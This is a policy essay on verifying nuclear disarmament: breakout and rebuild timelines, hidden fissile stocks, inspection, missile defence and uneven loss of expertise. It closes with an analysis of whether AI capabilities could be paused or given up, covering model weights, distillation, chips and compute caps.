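If state A needs 10 weeks to rebuild, state B needs 12, and other states detect A's rebuilding after 3 weeks, they have 7 weeks to act before A is armed. If B starts rebuilding as soon as it detects A's work, A holds a monopoly for 5 weeks. These numbers are invented, and the other rows of the table vary them.

| Case | A's rebuild time | B's rebuild time | Detection lag | Time to stop A | Monopoly window |
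|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Slow discovery | 10 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Both rebuild 20 weeks more slowly | 30 | 32 | 3 | 27 | 5 |
| A has hidden fissile material | 4 | 12 | 6 | None | 14 |

Each week cut from the lag gives other states another week to act and shortens A's monopoly by a week. Hidden material is so dangerous because it lets A rearm faster and also leaves less for anyone to notice while it does. In practice, B may hesitate before replying, or A may bomb B's plants, and either would lengthen the monopoly.

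### Hidden stocks and old records

The fewer weapons other states have, the smaller the violations inspectors need to catch. Perkovich and Acton, in the Carnegie Endowment study, recall that when the United States checked Soviet compliance with the 1987 missile treaty, it looked only hard enough to be sure that fewer than about 50 banned SS-20 missiles remained. Those could have carried 150 warheads, which hardly mattered when each side had thousands. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that the tolerable error shrinks as arsenals do, so inspection must get steadily stricter on the way to zero. Allan Krass, an American non-proliferation expert, objected that this assumes distrust stays constant, when states might relax if years of inspection found no violations. That hope is reasonable, but inspectors might also find no violations because a stock was well hidden.

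Inspectors could probably confirm that a state had dismantled the warheads it declared. They would tag and seal the containers, watch the gates of the dismantling plant, and use detectors that show only a red or green light, to keep the warhead designs secret. In 2009 no state had yet put a warhead through the whole process under inspection, but Perkovich and Acton thought that most of the problems could be solved with money and effort. However, a state that wanted to keep some warheads would leave them off its list. Warheads are small, and if they are shielded, inspectors cannot realistically hope to detect their radiation from more than a few metres away.

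The other check is to add up all the fissile material a state has ever made and compare the total with what it has now. The United States did this for its own plutonium in 1994. Its records showed 102.3 tonnes, but it measured only 99.5. Together with a similar gap for uranium, the missing 2.8 tonnes would be enough for around a thousand warheads. Britain found slightly more material than its records showed. Nobody took either result as a sign of cheating, since decades of processing always leave such errors. But a former senior Chinese nuclear official told one of the study's authors that the uncertainties in the American and Russian accounts were larger than China's entire production. Inspectors also have no way to weigh the plutonium used in nuclear tests, which for the United States was at least 3.4 tonnes.

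A full declaration at the start would still be useful. Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023), in *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that it gives inspectors a baseline that later helps them tell old bookkeeping errors from signs of secret work. They expect confidence to take time because some plants in the nuclear states have run for decades without inspection. Governments are not using that time well. New START expired "with nothing to replace it", according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a guide from the Vienna research centre VCDNP.

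South Africa convinced the world that it had disarmed without providing complete proof. After a long investigation, the IAEA could say only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium figures were consistent. Perkovich and Acton think the unusually wide access South Africa gave inspectors was decisive. South Africa also had a new political order and no enemy that feared it. Israel might be just as open and still fail to persuade Iran.

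### Plants, inspectors and informers

Inspectors would detect new production more easily. Large plants are hard to hide, and a state that cheated without using the known ones would have to build others and buy equipment illegally. Muti and his co-authors add that a state is easier to catch if it has to reverse several disarmament measures, even if each is fairly simple to undo. This is a good argument for dismantling many parts of a weapons complex rather than relying on one very thorough measure.

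Herzog (2025), in *Layered Verification*, proposes overlapping international and national monitoring of both disarmed states and advanced civil programmes. He accepts that it would be expensive and imperfect but thinks it could reduce the risk to a level acceptable to governments. The task would be broader than the IAEA's present one. A post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk points out that inspectors looking for signs of rebuilding would need access to very sensitive defence information and would have to monitor weapons work as well as nuclear material.

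The record of detection is mixed. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four clear secret efforts to build nuclear weapons uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Only North Korea went on to build a bomb. But inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme until Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, and the count leaves out any programmes that were never discovered.

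Governments have hardly used short-notice inspections, which seem the obvious remedy. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one, but in its first 11 years none did, despite suspicions about several countries. North Korea refused a special inspection by the IAEA in 1993, which seems to have discouraged the agency from requesting more. It is also hard to surprise the country being inspected. Perkovich and Acton note that Iran learned of inspections before the inspectors had left Vienna airport, because the airline sent its passenger list to Tehran.

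Intelligence agencies may find out about cheating much earlier than inspectors. Britain and the United States knew by 2000 that Libya had a secret enrichment programme, but the IAEA learned of it only in 2003. Some observers can therefore detect a breakout sooner than others, and what matters is how soon the states that have to respond detect it. Some of those states would have poor intelligence and depend on others to share theirs.

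People are probably the best hope of finding a hidden stock. Müller expected guards and experts to reveal one, and the physicist Richard Garwin added that its owner would have to keep records and tell a few people what it was for. Inspectors in Iraq got their breakthrough in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. An insider also exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only in 1989, 17 years after the treaty it violated. Supporters of whistle-blowing count the Soviet case as a success because one informer was enough, but sceptics consider it a failure because exposure took so long, and they are right if weapons could be rebuilt in weeks or months.

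### When governments would rather not find out

David Kay, who led weapons inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War, warned that governments sometimes avoid discovering violations. As Ford reports his argument, a government that confirms a violation has to respond, perhaps by rearming or going to war, so verification is "often twisted to avoid finding violations". Kay cited Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles between the wars, and American officials who overlooked Chinese transfers of weapons technology in the 1990s. He expected governments to be much more tempted to avoid finding violations if the required response was to rebuild a nuclear arsenal.

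Hesitation has the same effect as slow detection. In the starting example, if B spends 4 weeks arguing about the evidence, the time left to stop A falls from 7 weeks to 3, and A's monopoly grows from 5 weeks to 9.

Governments can also make the opposite mistake and see cheating where there is none, as the American and British governments did over Iraq in 2002. But Iraq was a much weaker country, and they were prepared to fight it. Kay's warning applies best to a great power, which nobody could disarm by force and which everyone would want to stay on good terms with. As a partial remedy, Perkovich and Acton propose letting inspectors presume guilt when a state refuses a challenge inspection. A refusal, like the seizure of a plant under the 1946 plan, is public and has a clear date, so governments would find it harder to explain away than a discrepancy in a uranium account.

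### Artificial intelligence on both sides

Allison and Herzog examine how artificial intelligence might change the chances of detecting a secret weapons programme. Language models could replace some of the experts a programme needs, leaving fewer people to recruit and fewer sites to notice. Other AI systems could search satellite pictures and trade records for signs of one. The paper's model scores each side's technology on an abstract scale.

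The detection score starts at 50 and the concealment score at 20, because the authors judge that detectors are well ahead today. Concealment then rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving AI for commercial reasons. Detection rises in two small jumps over ten years, because governments have tended to improve it only after a crisis. The gap between the scores determines the chance of catching a secret programme, which never falls below 10 per cent. States start such programmes at a combined rate of 5 per cent a year.

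The model's runs start with concealment technology doubling every 36, 25 or 7 months. One variation adds a crash programme for detection, with three larger jumps beginning after one year. In another, states attempt up to four times as many breakouts once concealment is far ahead. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected breakout in ten years.

| AI progress | Slow detection upgrades | Crash programme | Slow upgrades, more attempts | Crash programme, more attempts |
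|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early spending on detection almost removes the risk if AI progress is limited, but makes little difference if progress is very fast. In that case, Allison and Herzog would put more effort into controlling AI models and reducing states' desire for nuclear weapons.

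The paper presents the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast. This is wise because the assumptions largely determine the results. If the chance of an attempt is 5 per cent a year, the expected number of attempts in a decade is 0.5. The model assumes that at least a tenth of attempts are detected, so at most 0.45 go undetected on average, and the risk is at most 36 per cent unless states try more often. The 33 per cent in the table therefore assumes that detection almost completely fails. One sensitivity result also looks wrong. The paper reports that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but by its own equation the expected number of undetected attempts would fall by only about 6 per cent.

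The 5 per cent comes from assuming that about ten technically advanced countries without the bomb each have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in any year. A disarmed world would add nine former nuclear states, with more experience and perhaps hidden material. The limited case also assumes that language models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, a point they have already passed in mathematics. More importantly for deterrence by rebuilding, the model covers only whether anyone detects a breakout, not how soon.

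### A chain of sites

Even if B discovers the breakout in time, it still has to complete its own weapons. In the starting example, A has a bomb in week 10 and B would have one in week 15. If A then attacked B's plants and set the work back by 20 weeks, A's monopoly would last 25 weeks instead of 5.

A cheating state could attack before it had built a bomb. Peter Wilson of RAND and the Russian security scholar Alexei Arbatov both worried that a state with good conventional missiles could use them to cripple a rival's ability to rebuild. An early strike would reveal the breakout and give other states more time to act, but they might not be able to do much if the cheating state were a great power.

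Rebuilding is vulnerable to attack because it needs a series of sites. Material has to leave a store, pass through a component factory and an assembly plant, and reach a missile or aircraft with a trained crew and working communications. If there are six such links and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all six survive is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Duplicating every link raises that to about 94 per cent if the two copies fail independently, but the state must then build, staff and protect 12 sites.

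The United States has moved in the other direction. Weapons experts told Ford that a very simple conventional attack on Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart its warheads, would immediately cripple the whole weapons complex. Duplicate plants would be expensive even if they stood idle. A 1992 study found that halving the rate of American weapons production had barely reduced the size or cost of the complex, because most of the expense is fixed.

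Drell and Jeanloz were more hopeful, arguing that tunnelling technology is now good enough for states to make a successful first strike much less likely by hardening, burying and dispersing what they would need to rebuild. Ford replied that protecting separate components in deep caverns is not enough, because the whole system has to work after an attack, including the transport and communications between the caverns and the forces that would use the weapons.

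The strikes on Iran in June 2025 mostly support Ford, since Fordow was attacked despite being built under a mountain. But Iran's missing enriched uranium suggests that material a state can move is more likely to survive an attack than a plant it can't move.

### Inspection against secrecy

Inspectors, however, are supposed to prevent uranium from going missing like that. Perkovich and Acton find the same conflict in Schell's plan. Schell wanted states to scatter their weapons plants if rearmament began, so that no enemy could destroy them all, but he also wanted intrusive inspections to make sure nobody used the plants early. The inspections would reveal where the plants were, and an enemy could hit them before they were moved. Mazarr, who faced the problem in his own design, conceded that verification and survival "trade off fairly directly" and was not sure anyone could resolve the conflict.

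States have partly reconciled inspection with survival for mobile missiles. Inspectors under the START treaties knew how many missiles the other side had and which bases they belonged to, but could not follow each one on patrol. Mazarr proposed keeping weapons in pieces, and states could move those pieces around in a similar way. They could not move a component factory like this, so the states that had given up least would be best able to combine inspection with survival.

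Ford fears that states that doubt the inspectors will want more preparations for rebuilding, such as spare components, scattered sites and regular drills, and that these will make inspection harder, which will deepen the doubts and lead states to prepare more. Muti and his co-authors describe the opposite effect, in which good inspection makes states willing to give up capabilities they would otherwise keep as insurance. Both accounts are plausible, and much would depend on how the first few disputes over evidence turned out.

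### Missile defence

Defences could help with both problems by giving states more time after a breakout and by protecting the plants. Keith Payne, an American nuclear strategist, argued that they would reduce what a cheat could gain before others rearmed. Ford, speaking for the Bush administration in 2007, took a similar view. He said that even defences a cheat could eventually overcome would give other states time to respond, which they would need given how slowly they had reacted to Iran and North Korea.

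Missile defences would protect assembly plants better than cities, provided the state has more than one plant. Suppose a defence has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, and a cheat has five warheads. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. That is far too high for a government whose capital is the target, and too high for a state with a single assembly plant. But if the state has two plants and the cheat must destroy both, firing three warheads at one and two at the other, its chance of destroying both falls to about 18 per cent. These numbers are again invented, and a cheat could avoid missile defences altogether by sending a bomb by ship.

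Missile defences would also protect a cheat from the lawful reply. The American security scholar Michael Brown thought that states might have to ban them so that a small rebuilt arsenal could still deter. Suppose that a defence forces an attacker to spend six more weeks building enough weapons to get through. If only B has one, A's effective rebuild time in the starting example rises from 10 weeks to 16, and B is armed a week before A can threaten it. If only A has one, B needs 18 weeks instead of 12, and A's monopoly grows from 5 weeks to 11. If both have one, the monopoly is 5 weeks again, but each state needs a larger dormant weapons complex.

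Müller's proposed limit on each country's defences would be hard to apply to the United States, which has spent far more on missile defence than any other country and would be reluctant to give up its lead. Payne admitted that unequal defences could make an abolition treaty much harder to reach.

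## What happens if some states forget faster than others

The argument for letting weapons expertise fade works best if all the former nuclear states lose it at about the same speed, which they probably wouldn't.

Suppose A and B are disarmed states, and that if A starts to rearm, B finds out 3 months later and starts rearming at once. The table uses invented rebuild times to show how much time other states would have to stop A and, if they failed, how long A would be the only one with weapons.

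| Case | A's rebuild time | B's rebuild time | Time to stop A | A's monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has forgotten anything | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Both forget equally | 24 | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| B forgets faster | 12 | 36 | 9 | 27 |

Equal forgetting is a clear gain here, because other states get 18 more months to stop A, and A's monopoly lasts no longer than before. If B forgets faster than A, other states still get 6 more months, but if they fail to stop A, it has the world's only nuclear weapons for more than two years. At 30 weapons a year, the rate the United States first planned for new plutonium cores at Los Alamos, A would build nearly 70 more weapons after its first before B had any.

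B could not do the same to A. If B broke out, A would discover it after 3 months and have a weapon 12 months later, 21 months ahead of B. A's ability to rebuild would therefore deter B quite well, while B's would do little to deter A.

Whether the last case is worse than the first depends on how likely other states are to stop A. If the danger grows in proportion to the length of the monopoly, a monopoly nine times as long is worth accepting only if the extra warning makes those states less than a ninth as likely to fail. If their chance of failing was 90 per cent with 3 months' warning, it would have to fall below 10 per cent with 9 months' warning. Sanctions and the threat of air strikes might achieve that against a small state, but they are unlikely to against Russia or China.

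If two states started with different rebuild times, the gap between them would widen even if both forgot at the same proportional rate. Suppose A needs 6 months to rebuild and B needs 8. If both times quadruple, to 24 and 32 months, the gap grows from 2 months to 8, and A's monopoly grows from 5 months to 11.

### Mazarr's answer and Ford's reply

Mazarr called this "a rather easy problem to solve". He argued that if some states let their capability decay more than others, the difference would be a few hundred weapons at most. That would not give any of them a first-strike capability, meaning the ability to destroy an enemy's forces so thoroughly that it could not retaliate.

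Ford replies that a few hundred weapons could matter greatly in a first strike, depending on the country attacked. He adds that decay could affect how soon a state has any weapons. If one country's warhead turned out to need a material that nobody could still make, as happened to the Americans with Fogbank, it might lose months or years at the start of a race.

Mazarr's answer is reasonable for his own design, in which both sides keep disassembled warheads and could reassemble dozens within weeks. It doesn't work for states that have to make new ones. In the example above, A's lead over B might never exceed a few hundred weapons, but B would have none for 27 months.

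Ford expects governments to anticipate this and to want new warheads before they disarm, designed so that inexperienced staff could build them decades later. Some might also want to test them. States preparing to abolish nuclear weapons could therefore begin by developing a new generation of them, which would be hard to justify to others.

### Why one state would forget sooner

A government that can order weapons staff to stay in their jobs has an advantage. Ford suggests that dictatorships and command economies might do this, while market economies would have to make a career in "not producing nuclear weapons" attractive to good scientists. The United States has found this difficult even with thousands of warheads to look after. Ford cites figures from a 1999 commission showing that 34 per cent of scientists and engineers in the weapons complex were over 50, compared with 20 per cent nationally.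 At Los Alamos, about 60 per cent of the weapons designers were between 50 and 65. A study of one plant's closure observed that the best workers leave first.

Decrees have limits, however. Designers told Ford that they learn their craft by working on weapons alongside people who already know how. A state could employ a thousand engineers for 30 years and still find that the younger half had never built a weapon. It would also have to pay them, and in the 1990s Russia often paid its weapons scientists months late.

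States also differ in how much they practise making warheads before they disarm. In a 2010 paper that Ford cites, Acton and two colleagues pointed out that Russia regularly remanufactures its warheads, whereas the United States built its own once and has since inspected and maintained them. They inferred that Russia could probably make far more plutonium cores a year than the United States, and called the difference "strategically problematic" in a race to rebuild. The difference in practice would also affect how fast each country forgets, because Russia would have more people who had recently made a core when both countries disarmed.

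It is easier to remember how to build simple weapons, and Ford thinks that countries with less demanding designs than the American ones would keep their ability to rebuild for longer. The most advanced nuclear power could therefore be among the first to lose the ability to reproduce its old arsenal. Achilles Zaluar, a Brazilian diplomat, argued in the Carnegie Endowment volume that Perkovich and Acton had overestimated the lead that former nuclear states would have over everyone else, because bombs like those of 1945 are old technology and destructive enough for most purposes. If he is right, forgetting would create large differences in the ability to rebuild only between states that wanted sophisticated weapons.

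Good records would slow forgetting, at least for the parts of the work that people can write down. This favours cheats, because a state that honestly burns its drawings will forget faster than one that secretly keeps copies. Similarly, a government that encourages its designers to move into medical research loses their skills sooner than one that finds them work just outside the treaty's definition of a weapon.

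Other industries can slow the loss of some of the skills without anyone cheating. In Britain, companies and staff move between civil nuclear power and the reactors that drive the navy's submarines, and the researchers Phil Johnstone and Andy Stirling have argued that governments support nuclear power partly to sustain the submarine industry. If Britain gave up its warheads but kept its submarines and power stations, it would still train people to handle nuclear material, work to very high engineering standards and run secure sites, but not to design warheads or make their components.

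Pakistan could lose its weapons expertise faster than India. India designs and builds many of its own power reactors and has nuclear-powered submarines, while Pakistan buys its power reactors from China. If both disarmed and closed their weapons laboratories on the same day, India would have much more related work for its former staff. Similarly, Ford notes that long-range missiles with conventional warheads would give some countries a reason to keep the crews and factories that nuclear delivery also needs.

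### Destroying plants as well as skills

Governments could make uneven forgetting less dangerous by also destroying things that any state would take a long time to replace. Suppose A and B in the third case both demolish their component factories, and each would need 30 months to build and equip a new one but could retrain its staff at the same time. A's rebuild time rises from 12 months to 30, because the factory is now its slowest job, while B's stays at 36. Other states now have 27 months to stop A instead of 9, and A's monopoly shrinks from 27 months to 9.

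This works only if B can train people while it builds. If its machinists need a finished factory to practise in, B will take longer than 36 months and the gap will widen again. Still, inspectors can confirm that a known factory is gone but have no good way to measure what a country's engineers remember, so it would be unwise to rely on forgetting for most of the delay.

### Disarmament by neglect

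Some supporters of abolition like virtual arsenals because they expect them to decay. In Ford's account, they hope for "stealth disarmament", in which nuclear states agree to give up their weapons because they believe they could rebuild them, neglect the means of doing so, and eventually find that they no longer can. Nobody would have to persuade a nervous government to give up its ability to rebuild.

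The hope has some basis. Peter Wilson of RAND predicted that a successful virtual arsenal would produce "a powerful sense of political ennui", and that officials would always find something more urgent to spend money on. American weapons experts told Ford that their country had several times declared little-used capabilities important and then let them disappear, including some it needed to verify arms control agreements. In 2009 the JASON scientists warned that the programme for checking the condition of American warheads was becoming inadequate.

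Armed forces also lose their skills. In 2007 an American bomber crew flew nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country for several hours without knowing it. An Air Force investigation traced the mistake to a declining focus on nuclear work since 1991. Bruce Blair, an advocate of de-alerting, expected a force that had not recently handled real weapons to make more errors as it brought them back. A state that neglected its virtual arsenal might still be able to build a bomb, but it would be more likely to have an accident with it.

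This kind of decay would be alarming because a government that relied on rebuilding might not notice it until a crisis. Suppose B's leaders think they could rearm in 6 months when they would really need 36. They might take risks they would otherwise avoid, or agree to cut their conventional forces. Harald Müller similarly worried that confidence in rebuilding would lead states to neglect the conventional forces they could have used to stop a cheat without nuclear weapons. If A had good spies, it might also learn B's real rebuild time before B did.

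B could find out how capable it was by holding a realistic exercise. But Ford points out that inspectors would struggle to tell an exercise from actual rearmament, and that an exercise during a tense period could set off the race it was meant to prepare for. A state would have to choose between reassuring its rivals and knowing its own capability.

Müller also expected the organisations that kept virtual arsenals to lobby hard for money and readiness, which seems to contradict Wilson's prediction of neglect. Both could be right about different countries. If laboratories secured funding in one country but not in another, the ability to rebuild weapons would decay unevenly. Neglect would make abolition safer only if it happened nearly everywhere at once, and nothing about neglect would make that likely.

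### Inspectors who understand bombs

Complete forgetting would also make cheating harder to recognise. In 1946 the consultants behind the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wanted the international Atomic Development Authority to do its own research on atomic explosives. In a passage that Ford quotes, they explained that only "the best informed agency" could tell where dangerous work began. The Authority should be the first to learn of any other material that could be used in weapons, so that it could extend its controls. The consultants were less certain about when this research should begin. Their plan, formally titled the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, allowed for a charter under which the Authority would take it up only at a late date.

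Ford thinks former nuclear states would need weapons designers to interpret intelligence about other countries, and to warn of a rival taking an unexpected technical route to a bomb. He calls this principle "set a thief to catch a thief". Governments would also need people who could make a bomb safe if they found one in the hands of terrorists or a cheating state.

Without such experts, the detection lag would probably grow. If A and B both need 24 months to rebuild but B takes 12 months instead of 3 to recognise what A is doing, much of the benefit of forgetting would be lost, because the time left to stop A falls from 21 months to 12 and A's monopoly grows from 3 months to 12.

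Recognising a weapons programme takes fewer people than running one, which makes the dilemma less severe but does not remove it. An inspectorate needs some designers and engineers, but not hundreds of machinists and process workers or a factory for them to work in. States could therefore keep only a small group of specialists from the weapons workforce, preferably in an international body that every state could monitor.

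An international group of bomb experts would become harder to maintain over time. Its first members would have built weapons, but the second generation would have learned from them and from documents, and the third from people who had never seen a warhead. Real research on explosives would keep their knowledge fresh but would also add to it. Staff would also eventually go home and take what they knew with them. Perkovich and Acton raised this problem for internationally owned fuel plants, which might train another A.Q. Khan. It would be worse with bomb experts, though recruiting from many countries would at least spread the knowledge more evenly.

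### Materials that outlast the experts

Hidden plutonium and highly enriched uranium would still be usable long after everyone who hid them had died. Half of the main form of plutonium in weapons decays in about 24,000 years, so a stock would lose roughly 0.14 per cent of it in 50 years. The main form of uranium in weapons takes about 700 million years to decay by half. Finished weapons do deteriorate, and many modern ones contain tritium, a gas that has to be replaced because half of it decays in about 12 years.

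Forgetting would make a hidden stock of material less useful in the short run. A state that had lost its skilled staff might need two years to train new ones, and it could often make new material in that time, so the stock would save it little time. A state that has kept both hidden material and its skills is more dangerous. If this let A rebuild in 4 months while B still needed 36, A's monopoly would last 35 months, and other states would have only one month to stop it.

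Submarines could give some states a legal reason to keep highly enriched uranium. American and British submarines run on it, and current IAEA rules let a country without nuclear weapons withdraw naval fuel from normal inspection while it is in use. France uses low-enriched uranium in its submarines, so an abolition treaty could reasonably require the others to switch. Switching would take them decades, but losing the knowledge of how to build weapons would also take decades.

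### Artificial intelligence and lost skills

Allison and Herzog expected that language models could replace some of the experts in a secret weapons programme. A state rebuilding after a long gap could use AI similarly, to search old records, explain them to new staff, check calculations and plan the work. AI would help most with written knowledge. It could not have found the accidental feature of the old Fogbank process in the records, because nobody had recorded it, though it might have helped the chemists discover it sooner. New staff would still need material, equipment and practice.

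AI's effect on stability would depend on which states have it. With equal forgetting, if AI halved both rebuild times from 24 months to 12, the time available to stop A would fall from 21 months to 9, and A's monopoly would stay at 3 months. With uneven forgetting, halving the rebuild times to 6 and 18 months would cut A's monopoly from 27 months to 15 but leave only 3 months to stop A. If only A had AI in the uneven case, its monopoly would last 33 months.

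States that kept large archives would probably gain most from AI models trained on them. A model trained on a weapons laboratory's files would be easy to copy, and a government could not prove that it had deleted every copy, just as it could not prove that it had burned every drawing. Inspectors might find the same model useful once the last experienced designers had retired, but they would have to guard it as carefully as fissile material.

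## Whether AI capabilities can be given up

Proposals to pause the development of artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same questions as nuclear disarmament about what would remain if the work stopped and how fast somebody could resume it. The answers depend on what governments want a pause to do. Recalling a model that its developer has already released looks close to impossible, and making everyone lose a capability that AI now has looks very unlikely, but there is fairly good evidence that governments could delay further gains.

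Developers train a model by using a great deal of computing power ("compute") to adjust billions of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and some suitable chips can then run the model. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. This gap explains most of the differences between giving up AI and giving up nuclear weapons.

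### Recalling a released model

A model's weights are ordinary computer files. According to Barnett, those of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are already widely used. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight, as Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). No government could find and delete every copy of such a model. A company that has kept its weights private can cut off its customers within hours, but it would still have the weights.

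A developer can delete an unreleased model but cannot prove that it has done so. Barnett explains that training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves numerous intermediate versions. Even a perfect log of the training run would not show whether a thief, or the developer, had extracted a copy by some other route. Perkovich and Acton described a similar problem with weapon drawings, but hidden drawings are useless without a factory. Hidden weights are more like a finished warhead that its owner can duplicate, because they work as soon as somebody loads them onto chips.

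Governments could try to control the chips that run a dangerous model. That might work for a while with the largest models, but the hardware requirements keep falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year.

Recall is therefore a poor plan, and governments would have to act before release. They may not have long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Theft could shorten that gap, and Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research group Forethought, that the leading companies are not on track to protect their systems against a hostile state.

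### Losing a capability

Even if governments managed to destroy every copy of a model, its developer could train another with the same code, data, methods, staff and chips. Code is even easier to keep than weights, because the files are smaller.

Data would be somewhat harder to replace. Anson Ho argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) that much of the recent improvement in AI has come from better data, including carefully filtered text and examples written by other models. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on it. But a developer that had kept one good model could use it to write training examples for a new one, which is often called distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities while using 3 per cent of the compute.

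Distillation works less well as the new model gets smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, gives mathematics competition scores for versions of DeepSeek-R1. The original scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. A single surviving copy of a strong model would still greatly help anyone trying to rebuild the rest.

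Methods spread quickly even when companies try to keep them secret. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced similar models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Ho suggests that part of the reason is a "four minute mile" effect, in which one success persuades others that the effort is worthwhile. Ford made much the same point about building a bomb for the second time.

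Copying takes work, though. MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the Chinese companies that follow the leading AI developers, still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They presumably have to find out for themselves much of what the leading developers have left out of their papers.

Tacit knowledge is part of what is missing. A team training a model on tens of thousands of chips has to notice problems early and judge which results from small experiments will hold at full scale. Few people can do this well. Barnett notes that still relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier. In principle, their skills could fade during a long halt, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected of weapons designers.

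A pause of five years would be much too short for that. Nearly all of today's researchers would still be of working age, and many would probably spend the time maintaining existing models, which uses some of the same skills. Fading skills would also do less damage than they did to the American weapons complex. When the United States forgot how to make Fogbank, it had only a fixed stock of old material. An AI company that forgot how to train models could still copy the ones it had, so the loss would greatly hinder further gains but hardly affect existing capabilities.

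### Chips and chip factories

Chips play roughly the same role in AI as fissile material does in a bomb. Nobody can copy them like files, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Chips also age, and technology companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, though a chip may work for longer.

Parrack puts the American lead over China in AI research at a few months, and Chinese spies could erase much of it overnight by stealing model weights or methods. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and Parrack expects that lead to last for years. China has strong reasons to catch up in both, so the difference is a fair guide to how much harder chips are to replace than ideas.

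Chip factories would be even harder to rebuild. A handful make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips, and they rely on an equally small group of suppliers for memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Barnett points out that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. The industry also depends on unwritten skill. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design, warns that if a company disappeared, much of what its engineers knew could be lost for good.

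Closing the chip factories for a generation would therefore set AI back further than any other single measure. It would also stop the supply of advanced chips for phones and ordinary computers, so governments are about as likely to agree to it as to close every civil enrichment plant. Limiting what people do with the chips is much more realistic, but it gets harder as chips spread, because inspectors can count new chips at a few factories far more easily than they can find chips already sold or smuggled.

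### How a fixed cap loosens

A cap on the compute that anyone may use for training would hold back progress at first, but less so over time, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress, though better data may account for much of it.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates in which the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of roughly three or four each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly factor of two to six. Ho's best guess is ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), falls to 16 when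 the median across capability levels replaces a weighted average.

To see how these rates would affect a cap, suppose a dangerous capability now takes 100,000 chips running for three months, and an agreement lets anyone use up to 1,000 chips without inspection. If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of *f* each year, it will be 100,000 ÷ *f*ᵗ after *t* years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chips needed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | When 1,000 chips are enough |
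|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50,000 | 12,500 | 3,125 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 33,333 | 3,704 | 412 | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 2 years |
| 50 times | 2,000 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 1.2 years |

Ho's best guess is that a five-year pause with a fixed cap would fail after two years. Governments could lower the cap as methods improved, but even if methods only became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall from 1,000 chips to about four by the end of the pause. Inspectors would then be looking for machines that fit under a desk. A cap on spending would loosen faster, because improvements in chips also increase the compute each dollar buys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that increase at about 1.3 times a year, or 3.7 times over five years.

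The lower rows of the table are probably too pessimistic. Ho doubts that methods alone could account for a rate of ten. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released nearly six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. Part of the explanation may be that some improvements help mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

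If that pattern holds, a cap on compute would slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. Developers limited to small runs would gain less from each new idea and would struggle to test the most important ones. The largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and check, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Extrapolating the results of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to large models gives an improvement of only 2.23 times a year. At that rate, the cap of 1,000 chips would last almost six years. However, this is a long extrapolation, because the experiments were at least 100,000 times smaller than those models.

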